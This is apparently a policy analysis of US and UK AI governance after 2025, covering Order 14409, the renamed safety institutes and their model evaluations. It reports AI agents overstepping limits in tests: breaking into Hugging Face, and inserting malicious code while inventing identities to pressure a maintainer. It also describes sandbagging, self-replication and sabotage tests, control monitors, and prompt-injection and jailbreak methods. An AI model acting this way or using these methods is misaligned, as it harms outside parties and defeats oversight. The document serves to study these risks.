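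1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to know whether its unfinished model is covered can approach the government. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
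4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model when it likes. The section rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licences, permits or advance clearance.

A developer can decline at any point before release. The 30 days also end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, so the 90-day period was either one of the few things changed after the leak or part of a still earlier version.

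The threshold matters more for alignment than the length of the window. A model that lies to its users and resists being shut down would fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking, while an excellent hacker that always obeyed its operators would be covered. Government testers might still notice misbehaviour during their 30 days with a covered model, though the order neither requires nor forbids them to look for it.

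The order also omits biological weapons, probably because by mid-2026 the government was alarmed about AI-enabled hacking in particular. Officials thinking about hostile actors in general would be unlikely to leave out bioterrorists. The order's voluntary terms fit the fear of losing the AI race. Its opening sentence attributes America's lead partly to the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

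*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress dated 9 July 2026, identifies several practical weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems also creates a new target for attackers. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearing house in its 2027 budget. The order left most of the technical work undefined, though the government later built a testing framework on it.

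### The order to suspend a model

The same briefing shows that the administration did not always rely on voluntary cooperation. It contrasts the order's assessments with other approaches, "such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model" that showed advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service gives no date for this requirement, so its account establishes only that the government had imposed it by 9 July 2026. It also does not identify the legal authority used.

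Order 14409 is unlikely to have been the source of that authority, because its framework is voluntary and it gives no official the power to withdraw a model. Knowing the source would show what else the government could demand. For instance, a power that applies only to foreign access would be of little use against a model that misbehaved in the United States. The briefing does establish that the government stepped in because of a model's hacking ability. This intervention went further than anything in Order 14110, which required companies to hand over information but didn't provide for taking a model away from its users.

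### An accord about who checks

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers AI in general, not only systems that surpass people. Renaming AI adds no safety property, though it will make federal documents harder to search.

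The same day, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The commitments are voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports the phrase "morally binding" for them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments have four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

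The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

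An intelligence chief therefore oversees commitments about "model safety", a phrase broad enough to include alignment. The deadlines specify who must check and by when, but not which properties the controls must protect. One company's auditor could spend months looking for signs that models pursue goals of their own, while another's could check passwords and access logs, and both companies would meet the December deadline. What auditors check will depend largely on the minimum standards due in January, which the companies will write for themselves.

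### The documents compared

The table shows the strongest action that each document attaches to a property. A dash means that it attaches none.

| Document | Alignment and control | Robustness | Misuse safeguards | Weight security | Fairness | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, 2023 | Reports of any self-replication tests | Guidance | Reports of biological and cyber tests | Reports of protective measures | Guidance and enforcement of existing law | Yes, to report |
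| NSM-25, 2024 | Voluntary tests of autonomy; research | Research | Voluntary tests, some classified | Help against foreign spies | Voluntary tests "as appropriate" | No |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | – | – | – | – | Ideological bias only | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research | Research, mainly adversarial | Tests with developers for weapons and cyber risks | Standards for high-security data centres | Ideological bias only | Only as a condition of government contracts |
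| Order 14409, June 2026 | – | – | Classified cyber benchmark | Protection while the government has access | – | No |
| Accord deadlines, December 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | No |

The Congressional Research Service judged that Order 14409 continues "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" (for example, "encoding alignment with human values") to AI security (for example, protecting AI from cyberattacks).

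The direction is right if one compares only the two big orders. Order 14409 omits everything in the alignment column of Order 14110, along with fairness and biological weapons. But neither example describes its order well. The compulsory part of Order 14110 covered self-replication, weapons, hacking and the protection of weights, but not a model's values. Order 14409's benchmark measures how well a model can attack other people's computers, which has little to do with protecting the model itself. A more accurate description is a shift from a wide range of properties, including a little about control, to a single dangerous capability.

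The shift wasn't steady, either. NSM-25 gave autonomy more prominence than Order 14110 had, and the Action Plan backed research on control after Order 14179 had omitted it. Length also distorts the comparison. Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while Order 14409 is a five-page typescript about one problem. An order that short leaves out most topics, and this one didn't cancel the Action Plan's research or CAISI's tests for biological risks. The clearer loss is NSM-25, which Trump replaced with NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, three days after signing Order 14409.

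Both presidents appealed to security, so that appeal alone can't explain why their documents differ so much. Biden used a defence law to obtain information from companies, whereas Trump has mostly cited competition with foreign rivals as a reason to leave companies alone. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Biden's government tests were voluntary too, and the suspension of Anthropic's model was more coercive than a duty to report.

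The two administrations also differed over where danger comes from. Biden's documents include unintended harm and count discrimination as a harm. The Trump documents describe unpredictable models mainly as an obstacle to using AI in high-stakes work, and they treat attempts to prevent discrimination as a possible source of bias. Concern for national security doesn't require either change. An official could believe that China is a grave threat and still want companies to test hiring tools for discrimination, as Biden's officials did.

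The power to decide which models the government examines has also moved. Under Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce set the conditions for reporting after consulting the defence and intelligence chiefs, starting with a published numerical threshold that any company could check against its own records. Under Order 14409, the NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible. NSM-25 had already assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA, but under Biden those tests were one part of a larger programme led by a civilian institute. Under Order 14409, a model's cyber capability determines whether the government examines it at all.

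### Scoring policy texts by computer

Six documents are too few to show a general pattern. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* is the largest attempt to score such documents. It uses interviews with 24 experts and a set of 91 model policies, mostly American, to calibrate a scoring tool. It then applies the tool to 883 US government documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University maintains.

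The tool splits a document into overlapping passages of 200 words and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for 31 short descriptions of policy aims, such as "Export Controls & Tech Sovereignty", then measures how similar each passage is to each description. It keeps only the highest match in the document for each aim. It then turns these matches into scores for five broad attributes, including national security and "safety and security", partly by applying fixed weights.

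A security framing does not seem to displace safety in general, because documents with a strong focus on one don't tend to score poorly on the other. The 20 policies that the researchers had chosen as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that attribute and 54.7 on national security. The EU's AI Act scored 61.4 for safety and 52.9 for national security, while the annual US defence bill scored 52.7 and 60.2.

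However, these numbers are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The overlapping cybersecurity items make up 35% of the national-security score and 15% of the safety score, so some of the agreement comes from the scoring method itself. Most of the similarity scores also fall between 40 and 65, partly because of how such language models represent text, so a gap of a point or two is meaningless. And because only the best match counts, a very long bill with one paragraph on export controls can score as high as a bill entirely about them.

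The tool has two further limits that matter more for alignment. Its safety score has no item for alignment, and the nearest, "Human Oversight & Accountability", has a weight of only 15%, so a government could delete every mention of misaligned goals with little effect on the score. The tool also measures whether a law mentions a subject, regardless of what the law does about it. Order 14409's statement that nobody needs advance clearance to release a model could therefore raise the order's score for testing requirements, because it mentions advance clearance.

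AGORA's labels can also help answer this question, since its editors tag documents by risk and by policy tool. Its entry for Order 14110 has 9 risk tags and 22 policy-tool tags, but a second editor had not yet checked them. Its summary of Order 14409 is machine-written and carries a warning to use it with caution. A related study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University covers more bills (1,804), but it traces how legislators copy wording from one another and doesn't score their priorities.

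A better test would score alignment separately and distinguish duties from suggestions. It would also need a reliable way to tell safety documents from national security documents, which has proved difficult. The researchers had two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, sort the 883 AGORA documents by their main attribute. The results broadly matched those of the researchers' own tool on antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but differed mainly on which documents belonged under safety and which under national security.

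## What changed when government safety institutes became security institutes?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Four months later the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute at NIST into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two bodies are easy to compare because both test frontier models under voluntary agreements, neither can compel companies to act, and in late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Their records since then suggest that a security justification does not necessarily push alignment aside. UK AISI has published and funded far more alignment work since its renaming than before, while CAISI's mandate omits the closest thing to alignment that its predecessor was required to test.

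### The American institute under its first name

The US institute began with the premises that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) lists its original missions as developing standard metrics for frontier AI, working with other countries on reducing risks, and advancing the science of testing, none of which assumes an adversary.

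Security agencies began taking part in the testing before the institute was renamed, so the renaming can't explain their involvement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had already set up a taskforce to test models for national-security risks, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce has kept growing under the renamed institute, CAISI.

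### The June 2025 mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". He also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was describing security as a pretext for rules he wanted to remove, which fits poorly with the view that the change was simply a turn towards security.

The mandate itself is full of security. NIST still publishes it, now with "SI" for "super intelligence" in place of "AI", on its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's name since autumn 2026. It gives the centre these tasks:

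- Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour.
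- Develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and ensure US "dominance" of international standards.

The second task closely follows the list of risks in Biden's NSM-25 but drops "system autonomy". Staff can still test for autonomy because the task introduces its list with "such as", and NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, so the institute had both lists for a year. Even so, the omission is the most direct evidence in the American case that a security mandate lowered the priority of control. The fourth task covers a model that secretly works against its users, but only if an adversary made it.

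The mandate's list of examples may omit control because of the word "demonstrable" more than the words "national security". In June 2025, testers had little evidence of models escaping human control to show officials. OpenAI's agents demonstrated such an escape when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, but it hasn't added control to the list.

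Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvão and colleagues saw a shift from managing long-term risk to speed and competition, and noted that OpenAI had asked in March 2025 for the institute to become a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed what MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* called a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The "front door" role was a continuation, since NSM-25 had already made the institute the main contact for AI companies. But Carvão and colleagues are more convincing about the goals of resisting foreign regulation and dominating standards, which resemble nothing in the founding missions.

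### Staff, money and agreements

CAISI is small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. It employs roughly 100 people, so CAISI probably has about 30.

The federal AI testing lab's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director has filled in since.

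The technical staff seem to have changed less than the name and mandate. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, more than a year after "safety" was removed from the centre's name. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing models and doing research much as it had under Biden. If they are right, the centre's daily work changed less than its new mandate suggests. Outsiders cannot check this because they don't see most of the tests.

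The centre has gained access to more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden years, and in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

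Access has not brought much influence. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer found that the decision came mostly from a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president.

### The halt on public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, which came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was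 to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought Order 14409 had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

Cairncross may have been giving instructions to a body he helped to run. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage CAISI. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

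Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to both men on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued on security grounds that public reports on the flaws of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings helped other researchers look for dangers.

The centre continued to publish some of its research, although by November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, had described it as having stopped. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the reported halt, and an August assessment of its successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November the centre released draft guidance on measuring *uplift*, the extra ability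 a person gains from using an AI system, for public comment until February 2027.

All three of those models are Chinese. If officials had only wanted to keep information about hacking from the public, they would presumably have held back the Kimi report as well. CAISI's freedom to publish seems to depend more on who made the model than on the danger it poses. A fairly innocent explanation is that anyone can download and test a model with public weights, like GLM-5.2, while American companies hand over unreleased models in confidence. The halt also reinforced an existing practice. On NIST's list, the assessments of particular models since the renaming concern Chinese systems, and the earlier joint test of an American one dates from late 2024. If CAISI has found signs of misalignment in an American model, the public is therefore unlikely to hear about it from CAISI.

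The other American names changed too. None of the new ones contains the word "security", and judging by names alone, the United States replaced safety with innovation. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, its forum for companies and researchers, the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States. CAISI became CAISSI after Trump's September order on "super intelligence".

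### What Britain announced

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

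The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It said nothing similar about alignment or loss of control, but Kyle's examples included neither, and all of them involved people using AI to do harm. Someone who had read only the letter could reasonably have predicted that alignment work would shrink.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, played down the change in a statement reported by DIGIT: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The record mostly supports this. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and how well safeguards worked. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected instead to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that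 the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, whose weaknesses could themselves endanger national security.

### What UK AISI did next

Less than a month after the announcement, UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for two problems, misuse and loss of control. It published a research agenda in May 2025. The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough measure of its work since then. Only one of the 25 posts from the year before the renaming has a title or summary about alignment, control of AI systems or loss of control, compared with about 18 of the 72 posts from March 2025 to October 2026. Classifying borderline posts differently could change the second figure by a few, but not enough to reverse the increase.

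Much of this work concerns *AI control*, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. One approach uses a second system to review a coding agent's actions and flag anything suspicious. To test such a monitor, testers assume the agent is hostile, try to slip sabotage past the monitor, and measure how often it detects the attempts. UK AISI published a study of this kind in December 2025, released a software library for running control experiments, and now has a team that attacks the monitors AI companies use internally. This is a security engineering method that treats the AI system as the adversary, so a threat model can include misalignment.

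Other projects look for misalignment itself:

- In April 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself and keep running without help.
- In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests of three Claude models, including one that Anthropic had not yet released.
- In December 2025 it compared ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.
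- In April 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety.
- In May 2026 it examined whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* devotes a chapter to loss of control, alongside chapters on safeguards and societal impacts. The institute has also published studies on topics beyond weapons and crime, including flattery by chatbots, political persuasion and AI's effect on productivity at work.

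UK AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026, its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects, with total funding of £27 million (about $36 million). That is more than twice CAISI's entire funding for 2026, but it isn't the British government's annual spending on alignment, because some of the money comes from partners and the projects may run for years.

In the summer of 2026, during a routine hacking test by the institute, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its test environment, and in October published an investigation of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attacked an unauthorised target.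 The test was designed to measure a security risk but revealed an alignment problem, and the institute had alignment researchers on staff who could follow it up.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. A wrong goal would usually come from that training, so this limits what the British work can achieve. The institute also shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. If that research is mostly about weapons and hacking, alignment makes up a smaller share of the institute's work than of its blog. The grants are better evidence of the institute's priorities than the blog posts, because they explicitly commit money to alignment.

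### The institutes side by side

| | CAISI (United States) | UK AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "safety" | June 2025 | February 2025 |
| Mission | Be industry's contact in government; test for demonstrable national-security risks; secure US dominance of standards | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI; develop and test mitigations |
| Control in published priorities | "System autonomy" gone from the examples | Loss of control alongside misuse |
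| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 |
| Alignment grants | None listed | 60 projects, in a £27 million programme |
| Published work on named models since June 2026 | Chinese models | American and Chinese models |

The British row on mission comes from the institute's current government page, which uses the word "security" only in the institute's name. The budget range comes from two press estimates. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million from Congress at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer, which includes the loan, puts the British institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's.

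The comparison shows that a government can justify an institute by national security and crime, staff it partly from the intelligence agencies, and still see its alignment work grow, which rules out the strong form of the hypothesis. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director since September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The alignment tests, the sandbagging study and the grants all came after his appointment, which counts against the idea that intelligence officers test only for the dangers their agencies already know. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had been at the institute since 2024, so continuity among the technical leaders may have mattered more than the director's background.

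The security justification may still have had an effect. Both governments gave up work on fairness. Britain did so openly, and CAISI's mandate contains nothing like the discrimination tests that NSM-25 had called for "as appropriate". UK AISI might also have done even more on alignment under its old name, since evidence of misalignment grew quickly after 2024 and any institute would have had more to study.

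### Other explanations for the contrast

The most obvious explanation is money. The US institute has about 30 people and $15 million, and the government expects it to test American models, assess Chinese ones and write guidance. That leaves little for research that may take years to produce a usable test. UK AISI has enough money for both kinds of work. But a small budget can't explain why the mandate leaves out "system autonomy", because keeping it on the list would cost nothing.

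Politics explains the wording better. Lutnick wanted to free companies from rules, and evidence that their models escape control is an argument for rules. Kyle also put growth first. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he went on to treat managing AI's risks as a condition of that growth. The two governments also have different companies to protect. Most leading developers are American, so a CAISI report that an American model had deceived its testers would embarrass a national champion in what the White House calls a race. A British report on the same model would do Britain much less harm.

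Independence matters too, although both institutes are close to political power. Leung advises the prime minister, and the British government now lists UK AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, although in August Dunton still placed it in the science department. But officials have used that closeness differently. The White House removed a director within days and had public reports halted, while UK AISI went on publishing unwelcome findings about American models and its own tests.

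Security concerns explain the halt better than they explain the other American changes, because it came amid growing worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the White House gave no reason for it in its statement to the Journal. The evidence on the other changes points mostly to the administration's dislike of regulation. British ministers used much the same security language but didn't share that dislike, and alignment did well there.

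Some governments have avoided both "safety" and "security". The institutes' international network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, who met in Seoul in July 2026, mostly discuss how to test AI systems well, and governments can cooperate on that without agreeing on why they are testing.

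More funding from Congress could help show whether money or politics explains why CAISI has published nothing on the alignment of American models. A House bill in July 2026 would have raised CAISI's funding to $20 million and given the centre a basis in law, making it harder for a president to sideline. A draft of a larger bill would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI gets. If CAISI had that much money and the same mandate but still published nothing on the subject, a small budget would no longer be a plausible explanation.

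## What do government tests of AI models measure?

CAISI's published tests mostly measure how capable Chinese models are, how easily people can misuse them, and how often they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. UK AISI runs similar hacking tests but also studies how models behave when nobody is attacking them. That difference became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.

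### The DeepSeek comparison

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports four main kinds of result:

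- **Capability.** The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.
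- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its own refusals. With a common one, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The hijacking figure is hard to interpret because the announcement gives a ratio without the two rates behind it. "12 times as vulnerable" could mean that attackers hijack one model 6% of the time and the other 0.5% of the time, or that the rates are 96% and 8%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want the rates.

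Another criticism is that CAISI's results may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which could have extra filters around the model. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' online services. That can only be true of models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's and gpt-oss.

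Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded more broadly that the report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the report covered three models from one company, so it can't show that foreign origin causes poor security, and CAISI's later results suggest that it doesn't. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

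### Measuring who is ahead

CAISI's next evaluations mostly measured capability. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, Kimi solved 50.5% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4, 65.6% for GPT-5 and 42.2% for gpt-oss, an American model with public weights. The published results also cover political censorship, but not hijacking or jailbreaks.

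The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is narrower still, covering only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing, where examiners use a group's answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the chance of success is

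*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*a* − *d*)/400</sup>)

On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

To convert V4 Pro's score into a lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which was eight months old. On benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, V4 Pro looked about as good as models only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of the tasks were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. Still, the lag depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking,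 software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and it estimated its only hacking score for V4 Pro from a subset of the tasks.

In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But the evaluation found that by May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left this out if it only wanted to promote American products.

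None of this measures a safety property directly. A capability score can help evaluators judge how dangerous a model is, but CAISI used the overall scores to track competition between countries.

### Hacking scores and what they mean

By the summer of 2026, the published work was mostly about hacking. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs scripts in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of possible milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

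In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on this benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a joint test of Moonshot's next model. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

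The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even completing the attack shows only that a model can attack small and poorly defended systems.

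The exact numbers warrant some caution. The joint assessment does not name the American models in its averages, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on that benchmark in one publication and 24% in the other, a larger difference than expected from the stated error of 0.9 points, so differences in setup probably matter more than the error bars suggest. The gaps between models are still large enough that these problems don't change the ranking.

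If hacking ability is a danger, the most dangerous models in these tests are American, which makes it awkward to read the results only in terms of threats from adversaries. The results appear as evidence of an American lead because the tests compare countries.

There is still good reason to worry about a weaker Chinese model if it is *open-weight*, meaning its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download such a model and train it to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall it. The leading American models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can filter requests and close accounts. The concern is about open weights, so it would apply equally to an American company that published a model as capable as Kimi K3.

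The institutes agree closely on the size of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model about four months older. The AI Security Institute put the gap at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it has been shrinking.

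### Hijacking and safeguards

The GLM-5.2 report is the most useful of CAISI's Chinese evaluations for studying safety properties, because it describes the method in detail. Its hijacking test works like this:

1. An agent works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents.
2. Testers hide an attack in one of those three places. They try 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios and pick the one that works best against each model, for each malicious task and hiding place.
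3. They run the chosen attack on new scenarios and count how often the agent carries out the malicious task.
4. Separately, a program keeps writing and refining attacks aimed at that particular model.

Choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and scoring them on another keeps a lucky attack from inflating the result. Testing with adaptive attacks matters because real attackers adapt. GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack and held out longer against adaptive attacks than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

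CAISI tested misuse safeguards in two ways and got contradictory results. It sent GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, and the model refused most of them even with a jailbreak. But the model never refused to build working attacks in the ExploitBench test, where the tasks stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either. The safeguards seem to depend more on the wording of a request than on what the model would produce. It's unclear how much of this is a fault, since software defenders also need to build exploits to see whether a flaw is serious.

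CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions. Companies often add *system-level safeguards*, such as a separate classifier that screens requests, to the refusals they train into a model. CAISI tested the American models without these safeguards when it measured capability and with them when it measured safeguards. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai applies to its online service.

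Each choice is defensible, because testing capability with filters on would measure the filters, and a criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 faces none. But together the choices make American models look as capable and as well protected as possible. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To learn whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than Anthropic does, CAISI would have to test both companies' models without the safeguards around them.

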